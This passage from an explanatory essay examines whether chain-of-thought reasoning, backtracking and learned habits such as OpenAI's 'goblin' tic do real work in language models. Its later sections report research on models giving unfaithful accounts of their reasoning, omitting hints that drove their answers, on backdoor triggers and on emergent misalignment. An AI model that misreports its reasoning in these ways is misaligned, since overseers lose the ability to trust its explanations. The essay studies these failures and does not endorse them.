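The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace before a correct solution, yet they generally did as well as the others or better. Mixing correct and swapped traces gave worse results than using mostly one kind, and Valmeekam and colleagues think this suggests that consistency matters more than meaning. Reinforcement learning on correct solutions didn't make valid traces more common. For the model trained with correct traces on mazes with randomly placed walls, it raised accuracy on such mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

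The two findings are compatible because the models were trained differently. Ballon and colleagues gave irrelevant reasoning to models that had learned from relevant reasoning, and those models did badly. Valmeekam and colleagues found that a model can also learn to solve mazes when its traces are irrelevant from the start of training. So a model may depend on the content of its reasoning even though it could have been trained not to.

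It is less clear why irrelevant traces help. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers on the maze study, compares them to mumbling to jog your memory, where the particular words hardly matter. Swapped traces might also teach the model something about mazes in general, such as which squares are neighbours. The comparison with the model trained without traces shows only that traces help during training. Stopping a trained model from writing its trace would test whether it still needs one.

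These were also very small models on a narrow task. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed acknowledged that negative findings, especially about smaller open models, may not apply to the latest commercial ones.

### Backtracking

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "Wait" or "Actually" and try another approach. This behaviour, called backtracking, looks like the most obviously useful part of a chain of thought. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found something like it in models that reason through internal states instead of written words. It counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three steps and another then led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those than in the rest. The paper concludes that revising makes the model more accurate.

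This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the cases with backtracking may have differed in other ways. Backtracking can also be associated with wrong answers. *The Shape of Overthinking* examined 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at mathematics competition problems. Isolated early corrections were often compatible with a right answer, but attempts that ended in a wrong answer more often had backtracking that persisted and clustered late. A model may backtrack a lot because its attempt has already gone wrong.

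*Backtracking is Decorative* tested the effect of backtracking by trying to remove it. The study found that the internal signal behind a change of course appears before the model writes the word that announces it. Removing that signal cut backtracking roughly in half but didn't change how often the models were right. This held across several families of models, on mathematics and other kinds of reasoning.

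In one model, the researchers mapped the circuit that produces the change of course. It has four parts:

- a sensor, which provides one of the signals on which the decision depends
- an evaluator, which tracks whether the reasoning so far is correct
- a gate, which combines the signals from the sensor and the evaluator
- an actuator, which produces the "Wait" or "Actually"

The sensor, evaluator and actuator already exist in the base model, and reinforcement learning adds only the gate. The gate is spread across the network, so a researcher can reproduce it only by changing the model's internal activity in many directions at once. It combines the two signals differently depending on the subject. A preregistered framework correctly predicted the gate's sign, positive or negative, in every subject the researchers tested.

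*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* describes backtracking as a key mechanism behind reasoning models' improved abilities. In its experiment, researchers found a pattern of activity in the base model Llama-3.1-8B and added it to a reasoning model built from that base, which made the reasoning model backtrack. This fits the claim that most of the machinery existed before reasoning training. But causing a model to backtrack doesn't show that backtracking helps it, so the removal test is more relevant evidence.

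Still, the removal test left half of the backtracking in place, and that half may include all the useful cases. Suppose a model backtracks on 40 problems out of 100 but needs to on only 10 of them. An intervention that stopped 20 of the needless cases would leave accuracy unchanged. "Decorative" is therefore a fair description of the backtracking that disappeared, but it may not apply to the rest.

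An unchanged score can also hide a small benefit. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and if a model gets about 80% of them right, its scores on two independent runs will typically differ by about four percentage points by chance alone. Comparing the runs question by question reduces this noise, but a behaviour that corrects one answer in 200 would still be very hard to detect.

The circuit also provides evidence about whether the behaviour responds to a reason. A mistake in the reasoning so far is a good reason to try another approach, and the gate's output depends partly on an evaluator that tracks correctness. Some backtracking may therefore respond to mistakes that would justify it, even if it doesn't improve the answer.

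### Backups and entangled parts

If removing a behaviour doesn't worsen a model's performance, another process may have compensated for the loss. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Reasoning or Retrieval?* that reasoning models reach answers by two competing routes, written reasoning and retrieval from memory. If a model can use either, corrupting its written reasoning may leave the answer unchanged even though the model would normally have relied on that reasoning.

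The experiment itself can cause the switch. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b sums such as 111 + 435. The model adds the hundreds, tens and units in turn, so one step is 511 + 30 = 541. The researchers changed one digit, for example turning 511 into 611, to see whether the next result would become 641. Averaged over the steps, the next result matched the change only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the altered final sum, it gave the original about half the time.

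The model may have relied on its written steps until one of them looked wrong, although this result seems to show that it mostly ignores them. When Kang and colleagues let the model continue after the error, it openly corrected the mistake in 73.3% of the 60 attempts they labelled by hand. To test this explanation, they made the same change inside the network, at different layers. The model mostly went along with the altered number when the change was made in layers 5 to 19, but mostly kept the original result when it was made in earlier or later layers. They suggest that the early layers check the text for problems, so an error inserted after that check is missed.

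If they are right, tests that corrupt a step will underestimate how much a model normally uses it. This could affect Zhao and colleagues' scores, which also depend on changing numbers. It is less of a problem for their retraining experiment, where the model wrote its own reasoning with no inserted errors.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that something is useful because removing it makes the network perform worse. Naomi Saphra raises this objection in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*. By the time a part of a network stops being useful, other parts may have adjusted to it. Suppose the obsolete part adds 3 to an internal quantity and another part has learned to subtract 3. The two cancel out, but removing only the first leaves an error of −3, so the network performs worse even though the removed part was no longer useful.

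Saphra's example is about attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. In some language models, particular heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. A 2019 study found that removing these heads damaged a model more than removing others, which suggested that they were important. But among 25 models trained from different random starting points, Saphra's group found no significant relation between how strongly the heads specialised and how well the models performed.

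The group then studied how the specialised heads developed during training. The heads appeared abruptly about 20,000 steps in, and the model's grammatical abilities jumped soon afterwards. Both changes came earlier when the researchers encouraged the specialisation, and grammatical abilities stayed poor when they suppressed it throughout training. The suppression result is better evidence that the heads matter for grammar than a result from removing them from a finished model, because the rest of the network never adjusted to having them.

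Entanglement could also explain part of the drop in the loan experiment. The reasoning text may have stopped informing the decision, while the processing that produces the decision had adapted to following a few paragraphs of text. Answering immediately would then cause errors for much the same reason as removing the −3.

Saphra also describes a trait that a model needs during training but not afterwards. Webbing may help an animal glide before its descendants have wings, and removing the webbing once the wings work would wrongly suggest that it had never mattered. The loan model's remarks about nationality may also have been useful during training and then stopped being needed.

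A removal test on a finished model therefore shows only whether this network, as trained, does worse on these tasks without the removed part. Testing whether the model could have managed without that part requires retraining the model, and testing whether the content of a text matters requires replacing the text with something else of the same length, as Ballon and colleagues did.

### Why being useful is not yet having a reason

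Suppose a removal test succeeds completely, and a model makes more mistakes when it can't write "Let me check that". The model then has a justifying reason to check, but this may be only a free-floating rationale. It would be the model's motivating reason only if the model checked in light of the fact that checking catches mistakes, and a fall in accuracy can't show this. A heart, for example, has no motivating reason to beat, even though a patient would do worse without a heartbeat.

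A better test would vary how worthwhile checking is. A researcher could tell the model that a reliable program has already verified a calculation, or that a mistake in it would have serious consequences. If the model checked less in the first case and more in the second, its checking would at least depend on how worthwhile it was. If the model had taken in the information but checked equally often in both cases, its checking would be more like the lever-pressing of Adams's overtrained rats.

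Removal tests also measure usefulness against a score, and the score may reward something there is no other reason to do. If the loan model's reasoning does help it to approve Canadians, a removal test would count that reasoning as useful. But an applicant's nationality has no bearing on whether she will repay a loan, so it doesn't justify approving her. Conversely, a test that scored only a mayonnaise recipe would count the egg warning under it as useless, although the raw egg is a good reason to include the warning.

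## Tracing a behaviour to the training that produced it

Removing a behaviour from a finished model can show whether the model needs it now, but not where it came from. Tracing its origin requires evidence from training, such as records of what earned reward, saved copies of the model from different stages, or the texts it learned from. OpenAI had its own reward records when it investigated the goblins, so that case shows in unusual detail how a useless behaviour can begin and spread.

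### The goblin investigation

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. No test score or training measurement had shown a problem, and the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

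The increase was much larger with GPT-5.4. Most of the goblin mentions were in responses to users who had selected "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality that added an instruction to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy responses were only 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI points out that if the word had just become fashionable online, its use should have spread more evenly. But the clustering under Nerdy doesn't show that training was responsible. The Nerdy instruction might make any model mention goblins, and people who want a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more often. In OpenAI's figures, though, goblin mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, to about 40 times their earlier level. The instruction doesn't explain that growth well unless OpenAI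 changed the instruction's wording.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare model answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins merely turn up in tasks that score well. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. A reward signal unrelated to creature words should give higher scores to answers containing them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with higher scores for creature words in 16 of them. If those 21 datasets were independent, an unrelated signal would produce that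 result in 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time. Searching through many reward signals makes such a fluke more likely, but it would be a strange coincidence for it to occur in the signal for the personality where the goblins were already concentrated.

The audit doesn't show whether the goblins themselves raised the reward. Answers with goblins may also have contained more jokes, and the grader may have rewarded the jokes. A researcher could check by taking an answer that calls a software bug a goblin, changing "goblin" to "nuisance", and scoring it again. If the score fell, the word itself was raising the reward. OpenAI concludes that it unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures, but it doesn't report such a test.

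### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without that instruction. To find out why, OpenAI measured how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins throughout training, with and without the instruction. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

We would expect this if training changed weights that both settings share. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 1 in 100 answers under the Nerdy setting and in 1 in 10,000 answers elsewhere. If training raises the logit of a mention by 2.3 in both settings, the odds increase about tenfold, and the rate rises to about 9 in 100 under Nerdy and about 1 in 1,000 elsewhere.

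However, both rates might have risen because of some other reward or a batch of examples full of goblins. Ruling this out would require training a second copy of the model from the same starting point, with the same data and every reward except the Nerdy one. OpenAI doesn't report doing this, and says only that the evidence suggests transfer from the Nerdy training.

The habit also spread less evenly among ChatGPT's users than in the training samples. In OpenAI's figures, mentions rose by 737% under the Quirky personality and by 265% under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional. The habit may have carried over best to styles similar to the one in which it was rewarded, or Quirky and Friendly may have had their own rewards for playful language.

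GPT-5.5 then produced more goblins than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop:

1. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain goblins.
3. The model therefore mentions goblins more often in its attempts.
4. OpenAI reuses some of those attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
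5. Fine-tuning on these examples makes goblins more likely still.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were justified. The data therefore contained the kind of examples the loop requires. That these examples caused the increase is still an inference, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the faulty reward, and the reward may also have affected the model.

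### Rewarded in one setting only

If OpenAI is right, mentioning goblins had a selection rationale under the Nerdy instruction, because answers that did so scored higher. It also had a slight justification there, since those users had asked for playful language. In other conversations no reward favoured goblins, and they appeared as a by-product of training on the Nerdy ones. If a user asked the default assistant for help with a spreadsheet and the answer mentioned a goblin, nothing in the request justified it, just as nothing in a hummus recipe justifies a warning about eggs.

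The feedback loop would complicate this for GPT-5.5 if the fine-tuning examples included goblins in ordinary conversations. The habit would then have gained a selection rationale in those conversations too, but still no justification.

OpenAI first tried to fix the problem by retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often, which confirms that the personality's instruction was triggering many of the mentions but doesn't explain how the model had learned to respond to it that way. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out examples with creature words. Because it made both changes, a later model without goblins would not show which one had worked.

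Neither change came in time for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI told the model in its Codex instructions not to mention such creatures. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the list includes goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI has published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the habit back.

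People outside a company can rarely trace a habit this far. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern, such as the word "delve", that is only weakly connected to what the situation calls for. It discusses a study by Juzek and Ward, who identified 21 words that had become more common in scientific abstracts and that GPT-3.5 also used more than people did. Comparisons between models suggested that training on human preferences contributed, but Juzek and Ward had no reward records to audit, and an exploratory experiment with human readers did not settle the mechanism.

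### Just-so stories

Someone who had only the finished GPT-5.5 could easily think of a purpose for the goblins, such as making a bug easier to remember with a vivid metaphor or keeping the reader going through a long explanation with a joke. Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* warns against such stories. Europeans once believed that a bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest, because feeding the chick let it show Christian hospitality. That story fits the bird's behaviour, and it took an account of how cuckoos had evolved to show that the host was being exploited.

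Saphra thinks that researchers who study only the finished model are liable to tell similar stories. For example, some have found that words with a close grammatical connection have similar representations inside a language model, and have concluded that the model organises sentences by grammar. But such words also tend to occur together, so "football" and "match" might have similar representations just because "football match" is a common phrase. Researchers who observe training can see that models first learn connections between nearby words, and learn longer ones more easily when they can build them out of short, familiar phrases. This is better evidence of grammatical organisation than the finished representations are.

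She doesn't claim that every question about a model has to be answered from its training history. A researcher can establish from a finished model that a particular neuron responds to French, much as people knew long before Darwin that eyes were for seeing.

In an interview two years later, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra says most interpretability researchers study how a model works, while she studies why it works that way. Her main example is selective neurons, which in image classifiers respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though they look like what a network would need to recognise cats.

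This experiment avoids the entanglement that can make removal tests on a finished network misleading, but it doesn't explain why the neurons form at all. According to *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-authored, a 2023 study by Ranadive and colleagues explained this by showing that the neurons are left over from early training. They are among the clearest known vestiges in a neural network.

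Saphra also recommends comparing many training runs that differ only in their random starting points, as her group did for attention heads. Such work is difficult because companies rarely release copies of a model from the middle of training, or more than one run of a large model.

### Fixing it in post

Biderman and colleagues extend this into a criticism of the field. They think AI developers act much like film-makers who leave a mistake to "fix in post", after shooting. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the model's bias unchanged. The Codex instruction about goblins is the same kind of fix.

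They would judge progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties before training ends, intervene when training is going wrong, and eventually design training that produces the properties they want. Researchers can already predict a model's overall loss well, but they predict most other properties poorly. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in some profession at the rate found in official statistics. Matching that rate in the training pictures isn't enough, and nobody knows how to choose a rate that would work.

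By this standard, the goblin investigation explained the behaviour but failed to predict it. Before training, OpenAI could have run the Nerdy reward on pairs of answers and listed the words that earned higher scores. It would not have needed to suspect goblins first, because a program can compare scores for every word.

One objection is that developers have to reduce harm now and can't wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues accept that quick fixes are often necessary, but want a science of training to supplement them. A line in the instructions was probably enough for the goblins. But developers can only write an instruction against a habit they have noticed, and a model may have other habits that are more harmful and harder to spot.

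### Following features through training

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to track how a model's internal features form. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for something recognisable, such as the word "jump" or the topic of magazines. Individual neurons often take part in many features, so researchers train a second, simpler network to break the activity down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Training a separate network for each saved copy of the model, or snapshot, would produce a different list of features each time, and the lists would be hard to match up.

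A crosscoder solves this by using one list for all the snapshots. If aₛ(x) is the activity of snapshot s when it reads word x, the crosscoder computes

f(x) = σ(Σₛ Eₛ aₛ(x) + b)

âₛ(x) = Dₛ f(x) + cₛ

The first line combines the activity of every snapshot into one set of feature strengths, f(x), and the function σ keeps most of them at zero. The second line uses those strengths to reconstruct each snapshot's activity separately, using that snapshot's own decoder, Dₛ, which has one column for each feature. The crosscoder learns E, D, b and c.

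Training the crosscoder reduces its reconstruction error plus a penalty. The penalty depends on each feature's strength multiplied by the length of its column in Dₛ, added up over all the snapshots. Training therefore keeps a feature's column short in snapshots where the feature doesn't help to reconstruct the activity. If a model learns about magazines halfway through training, the "magazine" column will be close to zero in the early snapshots and longer in the later ones. Plotting the column's length across snapshots shows when the feature appeared and whether it lasted.

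Ge and colleagues applied this to 32 snapshots of two Pythia models, whose developers published copies from throughout pretraining. Most features began to form at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and most of those lasted for over 60% of the snapshots. Features that respond to the previous word appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help a model continue a sequence from earlier in the text mostly appeared after step 10,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

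Some features existed before training, when the model's weights were still random. They responded to particular words, weakened suddenly around training step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Finding a feature in a finished model therefore does not by itself show that training produced it, let alone that it has a use.

A column's length shows that a feature is present, but not that the model relies on it. To estimate reliance, Ge and colleagues multiplied each feature's strength by how steeply the model's score on a task changed with that strength, then tested the features with the highest estimates by removing them. One task was choosing the right verb after phrases like "The teachers near the desk". The two measures together could help identify vestiges, since a feature that stayed strong while its effect on every task fell to zero would be a good candidate.

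This study covers only pretraining, but other researchers have used crosscoders to compare a base model with its chat version. A similar comparison could show what the Nerdy reward changed. GPT-5's base model presumably already had a feature for goblins. Training might have strengthened that feature, or left it unchanged and connected it to new subjects, such as software bugs.

### Influence functions

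Another approach starts from the training texts. The ideal experiment would remove one example, retrain the model and see what changed, but no one can afford to do that for every example. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. For a training example z and a test text z′, the score is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, and ∇L(z) is its gradient, the direction of steepest increase. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. The score uses the inverse of H because removing an example moves the weights further in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in the loss on z′ if z were removed, so a positive score means z helped the model predict z′.

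Suppose a model consists of a single guess, the loss is half the squared error, and the training values are 1, 2, 3 and 6. The best guess is their average, 3. The gradient is the guess minus the value, and H is 1. The gradient is −2 for a test value of 5 and −3 for the training value 6, so the score is their product, 6. Dividing by the number of training values, four, gives a predicted rise in test loss of 1.5 if the 6 were removed. Removing it would actually lower the guess to 2 and raise the loss from 2 to 4.5, an increase of 2.5. For the training value 1, the formula predicts a fall in loss of 1, and the real fall is about 1.1. The estimate has the right sign both times but is much less accurate for the unusual value, 6.

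The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does in large networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets the score as how strongly the model would respond to giving an example more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of the result of retraining without it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted data. Asking how much influence an example had can also be ambiguous, because examples that come late in training tend to have more influence. Biderman and colleagues note that asking what an example did in a particular run is different from asking what it would do if the data were reshuffled.

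Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether high-scoring examples are the relevant ones. They removed every sentence they could find with a given grammatical construction from a training corpus, and trained small models with and without those sentences. One construction was the use of words like "anymore", which are normal after a negation ("I'm not playing anymore") but not without one. With 5.6 billion words and word pieces of training text, accuracy on these words was 86%. Without the relevant sentences it was 54%, when guessing would give 50%. The removed sentences had taught the model the construction, so a good method should give them high scores.

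The results depended heavily on the construction. Among the ten highest-scoring sentences, 86% contained the construction for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexives like "himself". A simple keyword search found the reflexives every time. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were loosely relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", 66% of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names. A high score is therefore a reason to look at an example, but it doesn't prove that the example taught the behaviour.

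A habit is harder to trace than a sentence because it can appear in many different wordings. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test text's loss with the strength of an internal pattern that represents the behaviour. The score then estimates how much each training example contributed to that pattern. The paper tests this on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice, starts to behave badly in general. Like the goblins, the behaviour spreads beyond the setting where the model learned it.

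Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, and ranked the examples by their estimated contribution to an "evil" pattern. They then removed the top-ranked examples and retrained the model. Another language model judged the retrained models substantially less evil in every case. The new ranking method did better than ordinary influence functions, and a rough shortcut that only measures how strongly each example activates the pattern was about 20 times faster. Because they retrained the model, their evidence that these examples caused the behaviour doesn't depend on the ranking formula being accurate.

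OpenAI could test its feedback loop the same way, by ranking GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples according to how much they contribute to creature metaphors, removing the top ones and retraining. The Nerdy reward would be harder to test this way, since reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples to rank.

### Riddles that misfire

Some mistakes seem to come from how often a text appears in training. In a well-known puzzle, a boy and his father are in a car crash and the father dies. At the hospital the surgeon says, "I can't operate on him, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. An altered version leaves out the crash and states that the surgeon is the boy's father. A model that still replies "his mother" has answered the well-known version.

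Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested nine models on 30 other riddles altered like this. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is three days later. The models answered 84.9% of the originals correctly but only 50.7% of the altered versions. In 90.8% of their mistakes on the altered riddles, they looked for a trick.

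This probably happens because copies of a famous riddle are all over the internet, nearly always followed by the same answer, so pretraining makes the opening words a strong cue for that answer. Fascendini and colleagues couldn't count the copies in each company's training data, so they gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and measured how closely it could reproduce the rest. All nine models could complete the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth" almost word for word. The table shows five of them.

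| Model | Originals it could complete almost word for word | Correct, originals | Correct, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to answer the original correctly and the altered version wrongly. If a model had a 50% chance of answering an altered riddle correctly, an increase in recall of one standard deviation lowered that chance to about 43%. This is what the explanation by frequency predicts. But Gemini 3.1 Pro knew as many of the riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 did and was rarely misled, so something else in training must also affect whether a model notices the change.

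Fascendini and colleagues consider the defence that looking for a trick is reasonable because questions that sound like riddles usually have one. That is a reason to look for a trick, but not to insist on one after reading "Monday". The models were somewhat sensitive to the change, using inventive reasoning on 82.7% of the original questions and 49.7% of the altered versions.

The 100 people who took the same test showed the opposite pattern, with 50.5% correct on the originals and 80.5% on the altered riddles. However, the researchers left out answers from people who already knew the riddle. The test therefore compares models that had often learned the originals with people who hadn't, and someone who knows the horse joke well might make the same mistake as the models.

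These were leading models in early 2026, but Fascendini and colleagues ran all of them without extended reasoning, and using it might have helped the models detect the changed word. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as Wu and colleagues record, but no study seems to have tested either on altered riddles by October 2026. The frequency explanation also still needs a direct test. A researcher could train two small models, as Sindlinger and colleagues did, one on text with many copies of a riddle and one on text with none, and see whether only the first gets the altered version wrong.

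## What models say about their reasons, and behaviour that defies them

Few people can search a company's reward records, but anyone can ask a model why it did something, and it will usually give a sensible answer. Most people will also give a sensible answer when asked about their own behaviour, but psychologists have found that these answers can be fluent and sincere yet wrong about what produced the behaviour. They call this confabulation.

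### Stockings and photographs

In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. When asked why, shoppers mentioned features such as the knit or the sheerness. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

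The shoppers may have been right about their reasons even though they were wrong about the influence of position. A shopper moving along the row may find that the last pair looks better made and choose it for that reason. Its position would then be part of the causal history of her reason, like the lottery that put Amelie and Carol in the same room.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment published in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the switches, a failure the researchers call choice blindness. One participant mentioned liking earrings, which can't have been the reason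 for the original choice because the woman in that photograph wore none.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often work out their own reasons from general ideas about why people do things. An outsider with the same ideas should then come up with the same reasons, and in several of their experiments outsiders did. So we have grounds to think someone has special knowledge of her own reasons only when her account is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

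### Carrying the one

Claude 3.5 Haiku fails this test when it explains how it adds. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the model adds 36 and 59. It uses an attribution graph, which estimates how a model's internal features influence one another and the output. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, while a parallel path uses the 6 and the 9 to work out only that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the one, and added the tens.

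An outsider would have guessed the same thing, because that is how schools teach addition. The model has read many explanations of this kind, but it learned to add by getting sums right, and nothing in that training required its explanation to match its method. The explanation justifies the answer, since anyone can follow the steps and confirm that 36 + 59 is 95, but it doesn't describe how the model reached it. "How did you get that?" can also be a request to show that the answer is right, and explaining how to carry the one is a good reply to that request.

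In another example, a user asks for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which is too hard for the model to compute unaided, and mentions having got 4. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about the same research, explains that the model starts from that answer and finds steps that lead to it, so the steps only appear to support the answer. Five times the cosine has to come to about 4, so the model reports a cosine of 0.8.

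### Hints that go unmentioned

The user's 4 was a hint, and the model could have said that it was relying on it. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often models admit this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their method was roughly as follows:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks it is A.
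3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and correct for switches that would have happened by chance.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions relying on the hint.

On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left it out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

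Removal tests on reasoning text are meant to detect a different failure from this one, in which the model doesn't depend on the steps it writes. A model may depend on every step and still omit the professor's opinion that determined which steps it wrote.

A model's failure to mention a hint is therefore weak evidence that the hint didn't influence its answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hint changed the answer. If the model mentions 25% of the hints that influence it, and never claims to have used one that didn't, an omission lowers that chance only to 43%, while a mention raises it to 100%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may disclose more of their influences. But a mention will remain better evidence than an omission for any model that omits real influences much more often than it reports false ones.

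### Tendencies that models describe correctly

Models can also describe themselves correctly when an outsider would be wrong. In *Tell me about yourself*, Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about money in which the chosen answer was always the riskier option. The examples never described this as risk-taking. Afterwards the model described itself as bold or risk-seeking, while a model trained on the safer options described itself as cautious. A model trained to write code with security flaws said, "The code I write is insecure."

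Someone who knew only that GPT-4o was a commercial assistant would have guessed that it was cautious and tried to write secure code. The models' answers were more accurate than this guess, so general ideas about AI assistants can't explain them.

These self-reports may not involve introspection, though. Fine-tuning could have made the model take on a bold character, which both gambles and calls itself bold. This would be similar to how Marks and colleagues think training works, by refining one of the characters a model can imitate. The self-reports would still be reliable, because the same change produced both the choices and the description.

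Betley and colleagues also trained some models to show a behaviour only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. These models could sometimes tell that their behaviour depended on something unusual, but they couldn't normally say what the trigger was.

The successes and failures partly differ in what the model is asked about. Risk-taking is a general tendency that shows in a model's choices across many situations, so a model can describe it correctly without knowing how it makes any one choice. The explanation of 36 + 59 is about a single process, and the answer doesn't show which method the model used, because every correct method gives the same result. Hints are harder to classify. The model can quote the hint from the prompt, and sometimes does, so inability can't fully explain why it leaves the hint out at other times. Training that rewards only the final answer gives the model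 no incentive to mention where that answer came from.

### Concepts a model can put into words

A more direct approach is to look inside a model for the information it is able to report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer l of the network, they calculate

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)

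Here hₗ(t) is the network's activity at layer l on token t, and h_final(t′) is its activity at the last layer on the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second. They average it over 1,000 texts, then use the result to convert the activity at a layer into a score for each word:

scores = softmax(W × norm(Jₗ hₗ))

W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activity into word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The highest-scoring words are those that the activity would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. Averaging over many texts picks out what the model is ready to say in general, including things it isn't about to say in this text.

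Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activity made up of a few such word patterns. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space can hold only a few dozen concepts at once and makes up under 10% of the activity inside the model.

To test whether reports depend on the J-space, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said "rugby". They also split the model's broader internal representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping only the part inside the J-space moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder at the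 same strength did so in 5%, and this effect disappeared when the researchers also stopped the remainder from changing the J-space.

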